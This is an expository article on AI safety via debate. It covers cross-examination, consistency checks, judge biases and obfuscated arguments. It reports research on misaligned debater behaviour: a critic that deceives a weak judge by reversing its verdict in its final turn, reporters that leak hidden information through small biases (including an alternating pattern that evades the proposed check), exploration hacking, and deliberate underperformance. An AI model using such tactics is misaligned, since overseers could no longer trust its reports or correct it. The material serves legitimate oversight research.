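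The hard part is working out which answer to expect, since "yes" and "no" are easy to tell apart. If an explanation says that an animal is a canine, and the system wrongly expects a "yes" to "Is it a dog?", a consistent "no" will look like a contradiction.

### One model questioning another

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, tested whether questioning could reveal a model's factual errors. They expected that a false claim would often clash with other things the model said. Their procedure had no restored copies and ran as follows:

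1. One model, the examinee, answers a factual question in the form of a claim.
2. A second model, the examiner, reads the claim and writes questions about it, which the examinee answers one at a time.
3. The examiner may ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns.
4. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct. If it gives no clear verdict, as happened in 9% to 15% of cases, the claim counts as rejected.

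The same model could play both parts. Cohen and colleagues tested GPT-3, the version of ChatGPT then available and the small model LLaMA-7B on 1,000 questions from each of four collections. They measured recall, the share of false claims that the examiner rejected, and precision, the share of rejected claims that were false.

When GPT-3 cross-examined its own answers to questions people had typed into a search engine, it caught 66.6% of its false claims (recall), and 70.5% of the claims it rejected were false (precision). Running each examination three times, and rejecting a claim only when at least two runs rejected it, raised recall to 76.8% and precision to 79.3%. Without follow-up questions, recall was 70.1% and precision was 66.6%. Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure caught only 20.7% of the false claims.

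Repetition helped here because a majority vote across the three runs decided the outcome. If one rejection had been enough, each extra run would have made it more likely that a true claim was rejected. The same problem arises when an examiner picks the worst of ten answers.

Even with voting, the method made many mistakes. About half of GPT-3's claims in that collection were true, and the reported figures imply that the examiner rejected about a fifth of those true claims, compared with about 28% in a single run. ChatGPT did better on another collection. It rejected 84% of its own false claims, and 87% of its rejections were correct. These error rates would be far too high for a rule that ends a debate at the first proven contradiction.

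Cohen and colleagues also told models to give false answers, which is closer to what a dishonest debater does. With three runs, ChatGPT rejected between 87% and 99% of these claims, depending on the collection. But the examinee had no reason to defend the false claims. A debater who expects questions and gains from withstanding them would presumably be harder to catch.

Unlike a restored copy, the examinee also saw the earlier rounds of questioning, so it could keep its later answers consistent with what it had already said.

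In one of their examples, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera, then says under questioning that the god is Hymenaeus and that Hera is the goddess of marriage. The examiner rejects the claim. It is debatable whether the examinee made a factual error or just used "god" to include goddesses, and another question about the word could have settled it.

### Later attempts to detect errors from variation

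Later work suggests that how much a model's answers vary can be a poor guide to whether they are true. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested several detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards. The questions were about scientists, and a model can get them wrong even though it knows each relevant fact separately. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

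On these questions, checking answers against evidence worked far better than checking them against each other. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning, scored 0.528. SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether other sampled answers support the original one, scored 0.580. A detector that compared the two candidate answers with the scientists' full profiles scored 0.987.

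A survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), reports that consistency checks depend on how varied the questions and samples are, and that many methods based on a model's uncertainty flag too many answers as false. Some errors recur every time a model answers, and *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these often differ between models. Qwen2.5-14B kept making the same mistake on some questions, and the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made that mistake too on only 9.6% of them. A second model can therefore help catch such errors, but in self-play both debaters are the same model and probably share them.

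None of these error rates carries over directly to cross-examination, because the detectors look for false statements and the examiner is looking for a change of meaning. A debater can stick to a false claim or word a true one in several ways. Comparing copies should be more reliable for detecting a change of meaning, since the copies' answers are the evidence of what the debater meant, but hallucination benchmarks don't measure how reliable that comparison is.

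### Stating the variation in advance

Another solution is to have the debater estimate how much an answer will vary, and then test that estimate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* does this for human judgements. Its theorem about published records does not allow for variation, so the paper has a second protocol for an oracle whose answers vary by chance.

One debater, the reporter, claims that a program would answer yes at least two-thirds of the time, where the program asks for human judgements as it runs. The other debater, the challenger, disputes this. They go through the program one bit at a time:

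1. The reporter states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on.
2. Isolated copies of the two debaters jointly produce a random number between 0 and 1, as described earlier.
3. If the number is no greater than the stated probability, the next bit is 1. Otherwise, it is 0.
4. The challenger may stop the debate if it thinks the stated probability is wrong.
5. If the challenger stops the debate, the verifier asks for that judgement many times and works out how often the answer is 1. The reporter loses if this is too far from the probability it stated, and otherwise wins.
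6. If the challenger never stops the debate, the reporter wins if the last bit is 1.

If the reporter supplied the random numbers itself, it could state an accurate probability every time and still pick whichever result it wanted.

In the review of caffeine studies, for example, the reporter might leave out a study and state a 75% probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the challenger objects, the verifier asks many people. The reporter loses only if the share who find a clear flaw isn't about 75%. Some people seeing no flaw doesn't count against the reporter, because it had already predicted that about a quarter wouldn't find one.

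Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long program, so the theorem requires a limit on how sensitive the program is to them, called the Lipschitz condition. A program is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of the individual judgements changes the probability of a final "yes" by at most K times the largest of those changes.

Suppose a program picks one of 100 judgements at random and repeats it as its answer. If the chance of a yes falls by one percentage point for every judgement, it falls by one point for the final answer too, so K is 1. Now suppose a program answers yes only if all 100 judgements are yes. If each judgement's chance of being yes falls from 100% to 99%, the chance of a final yes falls from 100% to 0.99^100, or about 37%. A one-point drop in each judgement has lowered the chance of a final yes by about 63 points, so K is at least 63.

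Under the protocol, the reporter loses a check if its probability differs from the verifier's estimate by 1/(4d) or more, where d is 150 times K, rounded up. When K is 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. A reporter who stated 75% would win only if the verifier's estimate fell between about 74.8% and 75.2%.

The protocol uses 192d² log 100 samples to measure a probability this finely. The logarithm must be natural, because the proof bounds the error with a power of e. For K = 1, this comes to 192 × 150² × 4.605, or about 19.9 million samples. A tighter standard bound would reduce this to about 3.3 million, which is still more human judgements than anyone could collect to check one step. The number also grows with the square of K, so a program with K = 100 would need 10,000 times as many.

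These constants are not final. The paper comes with a version of the theorem checked in Lean, a system for verifying proofs by computer. That version differs in some details, and according to the paper, the Lean constants are the ones to trust if in doubt. The main result is that, for a fixed K, the number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the program.

The theorem guarantees that the verifier accepts a true claim at least 3/5 of the time and a false one at most 2/5 of the time, if the honest side follows the protocol. With a majority vote over 101 independent debates, the right side would win at least about 98% of the time.

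Applying the same idea to restored copies would be cheaper, because running a model costs much less than asking a person. A debater could state that 95% of its copies will take "the iceberg" to mean only the ice, and the experimenter could test this by questioning copies. Measuring the share to within ten percentage points, with at most a 2% chance of a larger error, takes about 230 runs. Measuring it to within five points, with the same limit on the chance of a larger error, takes about 920.

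An honest debater who knows that her copies sometimes make mistakes could then say so in advance, and an occasional odd answer would not count against her. If a dishonest debater truthfully said that his copies would split evenly, he would be admitting that his claim had no fixed meaning.

### Small biases that add up

Any leeway for honest variation also allows a little deliberate bias. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study how a debater could use that leeway. The preprint is theoretical and reports no experiments with language models.

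A debater may want to win and also to convey something that is not part of the question. In one example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the debater also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can pick evidence that supports both points without saying anything false.

In the formal version, the reporter in the protocol above knows the answer to another yes-or-no question. It adds a small bias to every probability it states if that answer is yes, and subtracts the same amount if it is no. Holland and colleagues prove that a bias below 1/(16d) hardly affects the verdict. When K is 1, this limit is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, which is a quarter of what the verifier tolerates. If the program would say yes two-thirds of the time, a biased reporter facing an honest challenger still wins between 65.4% and 68% of the time.

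The printed proof of this result has a gap, because the exponents in one step do not follow from the bound it cites. A sharper bound that the paper proves later fills the gap.

The bias is too small to detect in any one round, but it always points the same way, whereas random variation tends to cancel out. According to the theorem, the information it reveals grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the bias, until most of the secret has been revealed. The paper's discussion gives a faster rate, proportional to the bias itself, but the proof supports only the squared rate.

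A tiny bias therefore reveals the secret very slowly. Suppose that K is 1, the bias is 1/2,400 and each bit would otherwise be a fair coin toss. Someone who counted the ones in the transcript would guess the secret correctly about 53% of the time after 10,000 rounds, and would need 5.76 million rounds to be right about 98% of the time. But a verifier who can't take millions of samples has to tolerate larger errors, which leaves room for a larger bias. With a bias of one percentage point, 10,000 rounds would be enough to reach 98%.

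A debater can also pass on information through which correct answer it chooses. Holland and colleagues describe a program that searches a list for any marked entry and may look in one half slightly more often than the other. Every entry it returns is correct, but the half the entry comes from is a clue to the secret.

To catch a persistent bias, the challenger can object to a run of recent rounds as well as to a single one. The verifier estimates the correct probabilities for the last W rounds and averages the reporter's errors, counting overstatements as positive and understatements as negative. Honest errors partly cancel, so their average shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√W, while a constant bias stays the same size. The verifier can therefore use a stricter threshold, 1/(4d√W) instead of 1/(4d).

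They prove that under this sliding-window check, an unbiased reporter with a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever the challenger does. They also prove that a reporter with a true claim but a bias of at least 1/(d√W) wins with probability at most 1/150 against an honest challenger.

To cover a bias of 1/(16d), the window has to be long enough that 1/(d√W) is at most 1/(16d). That requires √W to be at least 16, so the window must be at least 256 rounds long. Halving the bias quadruples the required window to 1,024 rounds.

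This adds work for the verifier, because it has to sample every round in the window. With K = 1 and a window of 256 rounds, one check takes about 11.2 billion samples, compared with 19.9 million for a single round. The debaters' work in each round stays the same.

The check also tests only for bias in a consistent direction. A reporter could overstate the probability in odd rounds and understate it in even ones to signal a yes, and do the reverse to signal a no. The errors would cancel in the verifier's average, but a reader who knew the pattern could still work out the secret. Holland and colleagues accept that their check limits the strategy they studied but does not keep the transcript free of hidden information.

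## What a contradiction costs the debater

Suppose 28 of 30 restored copies contradict what the dishonest debater now says it meant by "the iceberg", too many to put down to chance. Under the 2020 rules, the debater should lose the whole debate, however good the rest of its argument looks.

### One proven lie is enough

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. If the judge finds compelling evidence that one debater has lied, the other must be honest, so the liar loses. If both debaters agree on a claim, the judge can take it as true, because an honest debater would not have agreed to a falsehood.

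This makes a weak judge's job much easier, because he only has to recognise a lie rather than weigh two long arguments about buoyancy. Cross-examination is supposed to show him the lie as two short statements that conflict.

The assumption that one debater is honest will often be false during training, because one model plays both sides and may lie on both. Barnes and colleagues reply that the rule can still work. They want honesty to be the best strategy, and it is enough that an honest debater beats any dishonest one more than half the time. One side is honest in all of those debates, so what the judge does when both sides lie doesn't affect which strategy is best.

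However, it may affect whether the model ever learns that strategy. In one common training method, the model debates the same question several times, and each debate is weighted by how far its reward is above or below the average. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and a debater wins two debates out of eight, so the average is 0.25. Training makes what the debater wrote in the wins more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and what it wrote in the losses less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If the debater lost one of those debates because of a contradiction, training discourages everything it wrote there, including the true sentences. The true sentences are discouraged less in the long run because they also appear in debates that the debater wins.

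If the debater loses all eight debates, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. Barnes and colleagues similarly worried that a judge who always prefers complete honesty to dishonesty might not prefer a debater who lies once to one who lies five times. A model that began to lie less would keep losing to honest opponents and get no reward for improving, so training might never reach the point where honesty wins.

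A commenter on their write-up thought the rule might still reward partial honesty. If both debaters lie, and many debates end when one exposes the other, the more blatant liar will usually be the first to tell a lie that the opponent can prove false.

Some invented numbers show how much this could help. Suppose each debater makes one statement per round for four rounds, and the first to tell a provable lie loses. A coin toss decides if both do so in the same round or neither ever does. When 30% of one debater's statements are provable lies and 10% of the other's are, the one who lies less wins about 73% of the time. When the rates are 2% and 1%, that debater wins only about 52% of the time. The advantage of lying less therefore nearly disappears once lies are rare.

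The commenter added that this depends on how judges treat irrelevant points. A debater caught in a contradiction will argue that the point doesn't matter. If the judge always accepts this excuse, debaters can lie without penalty, but if he never accepts it, they can win by hunting for trivial slips, which even an honest debater's copies sometimes make by chance.

### How a court treats a changed story

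Courts usually punish a contradiction less severely. In *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe suggests that designers of AI debate could learn from evidence law because trials are among the few high-stakes debates. He considers debates in elections and parliaments, which also have high stakes, less restricted than trials and less aimed at finding the truth.

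If a witness in an American court testifies that a car was green but earlier told the police that it was blue, a lawyer may confront her with the earlier statement, and she normally gets a chance to explain it. The jury may then trust her less, but they may still believe what she said about the driver, and the side that called her may win on other evidence. Traditionally, unless she made the earlier statement under oath, the jury may use it only as a reason to doubt her, not as evidence that the car was blue.

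The jury doesn't assume that either side is completely honest, and it knows that honest witnesses misremember things, so it can penalize small slips lightly and serious lies heavily. This would reward a debater for becoming less dishonest. But the jury has to decide how much each contradiction matters, and the 2020 rule was meant to spare a weak judge that decision.

A reader who summarised O'Keefe's post noted that courts admit most evidence by default, but that many of the exceptions exist because the people deciding the facts are fallible. The reader also cautioned that rules designed for questions of guilt and innocence may not suit AI debate. The rule that gives witnesses a chance to explain might carry over. An honest debater could use it to explain that its copy had worded an answer badly, but a dishonest debater could use it to reinterpret its claim again.

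### A critic that changed sides in its last turn

In 2026, researchers training models to debate saw what can happen when a contradiction carries no penalty. Both debaters were versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available language model, and they argued about problems from the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition math questions. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model. The researchers repeated the training with a stronger judge, the same model the debaters had started from. Neither judge was updated during training.

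The longer version of the debate ran as follows:

1. The solver proposes a solution.
2. The critic comments on it.
3. The solver replies.
4. The critic makes a final statement.
5. The judge decides whether the solution is valid.

The shorter version ended after the critic's first comment. Two other kinds of training had no critic. In one, the judge graded the solution by itself, which the researchers expected to give the worst results. In the other, the reward came from the known correct answers, which they expected to give the best. Each training step used 64 problems, with eight debates on each. None of these debates included cross-examination.

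The solver's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weaker judge, both versions of debate did better than training against the judge alone but worse than training on the known answers. With the stronger judge, all four methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start.

But the verdicts got worse as the solutions improved. In the longer debates, the weaker judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge also began to reject more correct solutions, though more slowly and to a lesser extent.

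The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it contained a mistake. In the longer debates, it first wrote that the solution appeared correct, then declared it incorrect in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The researchers call this a "back-stab" strategy.

Both of the critic's statements were in the transcript, separated only by the solver's reply, so exposing this contradiction didn't require a restored copy. The weak judge still sided with the critic. The critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, and no rule penalized it for changing its verdict. A record of a debater's earlier statements constrains the debater only if contradicting them is penalized.

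The researchers blame the critic's lack of incentive to be honest and its advantage in speaking last. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would solve the problem or just lead the critic to learn subtler tricks.

Penalizing every change of verdict would go too far, because a critic that misses a mistake at first should be free to point it out later. The rule could require the critic to withdraw its earlier verdict openly and name the step that led to the change. The solver would then need a chance to answer, since a critic could invent a reason as easily as an objection.

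The solver was able to keep improving while the judge got worse because training depends on which solutions do better than others. A judge that is wrong most of the time can still improve the solver if it accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. Suppose it accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones. It wrongly rejects 90% of correct solutions, but a correct solution is still five times as likely as an incorrect one to earn a reward. This advantage would disappear if the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything.

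These results come from running each version once, with a single random seed. The researchers say their other experiments gave consistent results, but they had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for training without a critic, and they had not tested which parts of the debate helped. They offer the runs as an illustration and make no firm claim about which method is best.

### Whether judges can apply the penalty

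A judge can punish a contradiction only if he notices it and cares more about it than about how the debaters write. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how easily style can sway human judges. They had language models argue over who was guilty in four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. Some versions were longer, some used more jargon, some contained logical fallacies, and some relied on people's tendency to stick with what they hear first.

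Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that received it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The four techniques had similar estimated effects, between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so arbitrary jargon or padding would probably have less effect.

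Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side that was using such a technique. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the technique may have protected them from it, but participants answered the question about bias only after giving their verdict, so those who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it biased.

Participants named the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Each story kept the same speaking order in every version, so part of this gap may reflect differences between the four stories. In the mathematics debates, however, the critic benefited from speaking last. Under the 2020 rules, both debaters write at the same time, so neither can adapt to what the other has just written, but the judge still has to read one first.

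One finding from Liu and colleagues suggests that cross-examination might help, although their debaters could not question each other. Participants who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other kinds of reasons. Like physical evidence, two conflicting answers from the same debater give the judge something concrete to check. But the difference in accuracy is only a correlation, and people who were good at solving mysteries may have paid more attention to physical evidence.

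Carro and colleagues, who found that debate helped human judges more than AI judges, didn't use cross-examination either. They did try to prevent one of the problems it is meant to solve, which is that a debater can use ambiguous language to drift towards its opponent's position. Their instructions told each debater to keep to a single line of reasoning. This is a reasonable precaution when debaters follow instructions, but a model trained to win would have a reason to ignore this one.

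Some of their AI judges seemed to use the debate to confirm what they already believed. Before each debate, the researchers gave judges either a true or a false general belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% over the debate when it was given a false belief, and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was given a true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after a false belief. Since the beliefs were part of the judges' instructions, a judge that held on to them may partly have been following instructions. But the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% without any such instruction.

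A judge who favours one side might excuse its contradictions and punish the other's, so it may be safer to ask several judges. Carro and colleagues found that majority votes among people who had each read the debate were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards didn't improve their accuracy. When the researchers required panels of three identical AI judges to agree, the judge in the minority changed its answer 53.8% of the time, and those in the majority changed theirs 5.1% of the time. Judges deciding whether two answers conflict should therefore probably vote separately.

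Kenton and colleagues, who didn't use cross-examination, have shown that debate training can work even when nobody punishes the critic for lying. Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between their best accuracy from training against the judge alone and their best from training on the correct answers. Their critic wrote in bold and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject solutions for "catastrophic" flaws. They accept that the critic may lie, but they count these crude attempts to sway the judge among the main drawbacks of their method. They also concede that the critic's word limit may have kept out some valid criticism.

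Arcadia Alignment, a group that runs experiments on debate, found that simply having a critic may account for most of the benefit. The group generated many solutions and criticisms and selected the ones that did best with the judge, which imitates some of the pressure of training with far fewer resources. When it selected solutions for the judge's approval alone, accuracy on some tasks fell as approval rose. Adding a critic reduced this problem on coding tasks and formal proofs, but selecting the critic's most effective attacks gave no clear further improvement. The group used no cross-examination and only 28 selected problems in its main experiments, so the results don't settle how much the critic's honesty matters.

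Arcadia Alignment also noticed judges penalizing the wrong behaviour. Its debaters could not reason privately before writing, so a critic would often allege several flaws, realize that they weren't flaws, and then find a real one. By that point, the judge distrusted everything the critic wrote. The judge in the mathematics debates had made the opposite mistake by not penalizing a critic's opportunistic reversal. A debater trained under judges who distrust corrections could learn to defend a mistaken objection to the end. Private reasoning would avoid some of these false starts, but judges would also have to treat an open correction differently from a silent change.

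Cross-examination should make contradictions easier to see, but none of these experiments measured how often a judge rules against a debater after seeing one, which is the main question about the penalty. An experimenter could measure it by putting known contradictions into some debates and harmless differences in wording into others, then comparing the verdicts.

### Keeping the penalty in force after training

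After training, the model usually answers questions without an opponent, and it is no longer penalized for contradicting itself. Any honesty that remains has to come from habits it acquired while training still penalized contradictions.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on such a model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is a somewhat superhuman AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. They define honesty as giving correct answers, and their argument has four parts:

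1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A model that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small when the model is in use.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

Cross-examination matters most to the second part. Buhl and colleagues say it stops a debater from defining a term differently in different parts of an argument. They say the rules of prover-estimator debate, which they use as their example, do not prevent this. They hope later rules can combine the advantages of both.

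The third part of the proposal is to keep training the model while it works. Every answer and action is debated, with the same rewards as before, and the developer regularly updates the model on the results. A model that behaves well only during training would then have no chance to stop, because training would never end and it would still lose reward for contradicting itself.

There is still a delay between a mistake and the update that discourages it. If a single decision can do at most ρ damage, and the model makes k decisions before each update, a perfect training signal would limit the total loss over T decisions to roughly ρk√T. Making 100 times as many decisions raises this limit only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. But the limit is useful only if ρk is small, because if one wrong answer could cause a catastrophe, correcting the model afterwards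 would be too late.

Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict what their imagined system can do. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and returns a report. The developer then resets the data centre. The company uses the report only if it survives several separate debates about whether it is true.

The argument also depends on good judges. Random mistakes should roughly cancel out over many debates, but the model will learn to exploit a mistake that judges make repeatedly. Being regularly swayed by how an argument is presented, as Liu and colleagues' participants were on average, would be such a mistake. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to secure, and do not think anyone could make a strong safety case along these lines yet.

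### Behaviour that training never gets to reward

Even a perfect judge can reward only what a debater does, so training can't reinforce a kind of honest answer that the model never tries. In exploration hacking, a model avoids behaviour that would earn a high reward so that training doesn't make that behaviour more common. For example, a debater might never raise a type of objection that it doesn't want people to know about.

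Self-play could make contradictions harder to detect. Cross-examination exposes a contradiction only if the opponent asks the right question, and in self-play the opponent is the same model. If both sides avoid questions about some subject, the transcripts will contain no contradictions about it for the judge to penalize.

In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied models that they had deliberately made to underperform on health questions, to see whether debate training would remove the fault. In one experiment, a critic accepted false claims about health even though it could answer the same questions correctly. The judge always rewarded the critic for rejecting a falsehood, but some versions of the judge often failed to penalize it for accepting one. The critic improved more slowly when the judge missed more of these mistakes. Even when the judge missed none, the critic recovered slowly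 and was still improving when the experiment ended.

The other experiment used self-play to train two debaters that were instructed to answer badly only on health questions. They recovered more slowly on health than on other subjects, and longer debates widened the gap. The debaters agreed less often on health questions than on others, and the judge usually noticed and penalized their attempts to underperform. Both findings count against the researchers' first suspicion, that the debaters were helping each other deceive the judge.

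Lessons from other subjects no longer carried over to health, an effect the researchers call generalisation splitting. When half of the training questions were about health, the debaters improved equally fast on health and on other subjects. When the researchers removed the instruction to underperform, training on other subjects alone restored nearly all of the debaters' accuracy on health. So a judge can apply the penalty correctly every time and still have little effect on debaters in subjects that rarely come up in training.

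The same could happen with contradictions. A model that loses physics debates for changing its meaning may learn to keep its claims fixed in physics, but not in a subject where it has learned to reason differently and seldom faces questions. Brown and colleagues didn't test this, because their experiments didn't use cross-examination. They also used small models, multiple-choice questions and faults they had planted deliberately, and they did not try any realistic remedies.

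Buhl and colleagues make the absence of exploration hacking one of the main conditions of their safety case. As one check, they suggest training one debater further while keeping the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward doesn't fall much, they would count this as evidence that it had not been holding back. They also suggest taking many samples from a model the developer trusts, picking the best, and using it to estimate how much more reward is available. They do not yet know how to make such checks reliable.

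## Arguments that are consistent and still wrong

Cross-examination catches debaters who change their story, but a debater can sometimes defend a wrong argument without doing so. Barnes ran into this while playing both sides of a debate about whether one of two pipes squirts water further than the other. Barnes and colleagues write that she believed both pipes had to squirt equally far without friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine.

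For the dishonest side, she used the Bernoulli principle, which says that a fluid has lower pressure where it flows faster, provided that it doesn't gain height or lose energy. The principle seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure than the other, which would make its water squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say which step was false, and neither could her opponent, because she was playing both sides.

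She could have asked the judge to prefer the perpetual-motion argument because it was simpler. But then he would have had to weigh two large arguments against each other, and recursion was meant to make that unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 update is about this problem. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is large and has very few flaws, and neither debater knows where they are. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

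Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, picks some number X, and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which could also find the factors. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. They expect less obvious cases to be harder to tell apart from honest arguments.

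The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw in his argument is. To defend a false claim F, he picks a statement A that he thinks is as likely to be true as false, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. He can split each claim again the same way, using a new statement each time, which leaves one false claim among four, then among eight, and so on. In a physics debate, he would choose statements that an honest debater could plausibly make.

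### One flaw among N parts

After ten such splits, the argument has 1,024 parts, one of which is false. In each round, the honest debater has to choose a half to challenge without knowing which half contains the flaw. She has a 1/2 chance of choosing correctly each time, so she reaches the flaw with probability 1/1,024, or 1/N for an argument with N parts. In all the other debates, the judge examines a sound part, correctly says it is sound, and gives the dishonest debater the win.

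| Rounds of halving | Parts | Chance of reaching the flaw in one debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 95 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 3,067 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% | about 3.1 million |

Having several errors to find may not help her much. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the debaters can count exactly only over short ranges and have to estimate over long ones. Suppose the dishonest debater overstates a total by 8 and splits the excess evenly each time the debate halves the range. The excess in the remaining range is about 1 after three halvings, and after ten, the range the debaters finally check usually contains no error.

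A judge who finds one part of an argument sound learns almost nothing about the rest. Suppose he thinks an argument is equally likely to be entirely correct or to have one flaw among its 1,024 parts. If he checks one part at random and finds it sound, his confidence that the whole argument is correct should rise only from 50% to 50.02%.

The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for comparison, and some had around 30 parts before they were half finished. A dishonest debater can say that such an argument contains a flaw he can't locate, just as an honest debater says of an obfuscated argument.

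The judge can still rely on an argument if it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Suppose a conclusion fails only when at least 200 of its 1,000 supporting parts are false. If it does fail, a random check finds a false part at least 20% of the time, and ten checks find at least one about 89% of the time or more. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust only arguments that are robust in this way or small enough to search. They believed there were many important decisions that neither kind could justify.

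This was a serious retreat from what they had hoped debate could do, and it was based on debates among a small group of people. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, a team member replied that they had not tested this systematically.

### Why the copies can't find the flaw

Under cross-examination, a debater can explain what it means by a word, but it can't point out a flaw it doesn't know about. The honest debater could ask a copy of the opponent about each of the 1,024 parts, and every copy could say that the part is true. Their answers would be consistent with each other and with everything the opponent says in the debate.

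Asking for probabilities wouldn't help her either. Someone who knows that one of 1,000 lottery tickets will win can be 99.9% sure that each ticket will lose. Similarly, a copy can consistently be 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 parts while knowing that the argument as a whole is wrong. Even a truthful copy would give her no reason to attack one part rather than another.

The proof that cross-examination reaches NEXP avoids this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the false step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that without this assumption, if exactly one answer is wrong and neither debater knows which, the honest debater has to check every step, and recursion doesn't reduce her work.

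The same blog post suggests a different kind of question, in which the honest debater challenges her opponent to solve a related problem whose answer she has planted. With RSA-2048, for example, she might multiply two large primes and ask him whether the product has a factor below some number. If he can't tell, the judge has reason to doubt his claims about the factors of RSA-2048. This tests whether he could know what he claims, which a consistency test can't do. According to the post, this works for some problems but not others. In a debate about water pipes, for example, it is hard to see what problem she could set.

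### The inventor's box

A Google DeepMind researcher suggested, in an online exchange with a critic of debate, that the honest debater may still be able to show that her opponent accepts a principle his argument violates. The critic had imagined an inventor who claims his box produces electricity forever. You have to argue against him in front of your boss, who doesn't know why perpetual-motion machines are impossible. Your boss is convinced when the inventor plugs something in and it runs.

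The researcher offered several replies. You could point out that a little electricity is not an endless supply. You could also break down the principle of energy conservation until you and the inventor disagree about an experiment your boss can carry out, though the researcher expected obfuscated arguments to be a problem here. If you knew how the inventor's trick worked, you could explain it, but this fails if you both know the box is impossible and neither of you knows where his argument goes wrong.

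The remaining option was to cross-examine the inventor, which the researcher described as wiping his memory and asking a new question. If he agrees in another context that perpetual motion is impossible, your boss can see that he is defending something he doesn't believe. The critic objected that the debaters are the same AI, so both would give that answer. The researcher replied that this isn't a problem, because only the dishonest debater would contradict himself.

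Cross-examination could have helped Barnes. A copy of the dishonest debater would probably have agreed that perpetual motion is impossible, and she could then have argued that unequal pipes would make it possible. That argument is short, so he would have had to dispute one of its few steps. But he could have replied that real pipes lose energy to friction. Barnes thought any correct argument for his side would have to involve friction or some other energy loss. He could then have accepted the principle without contradicting himself, and the judge would have had to decide how much friction matters.

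The examiner also needs a copy that has no information about which answer it is supposed to defend, a condition the 2020 rules don't impose. A copy restored to the moment just after the inventor claimed that his box runs forever still has that information, so it is unlikely to call such boxes impossible.

The critic asked why, if such a copy answers honestly, we shouldn't just ask it about the box and skip the debate. The researcher answered that nobody has to assume the model is honest. Penalizing inconsistency gives an advantage to any debater who answers honestly everywhere, so training should favour honesty. To defend the box consistently, a model would have to deny the conservation of energy whenever anyone asked, and it would lose other debates as a result. But it could keep up a false claim that matters to only one question with very little effect on its other debates. The method is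 therefore most promising when a false conclusion conflicts with a principle that comes up in many debates.

The judge also has to understand the principle and see that the argument violates it. Sometimes the honest debater's suspicion comes from intuition rather than a principle. In a reply under the December 2020 update, a team member gave the example of a person who has solved many physics problems and feels that one approach will get messy. A copy of the opponent might admit to the same feeling, but the judge wouldn't know how much weight to give it.

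### Rewarding accurate doubt

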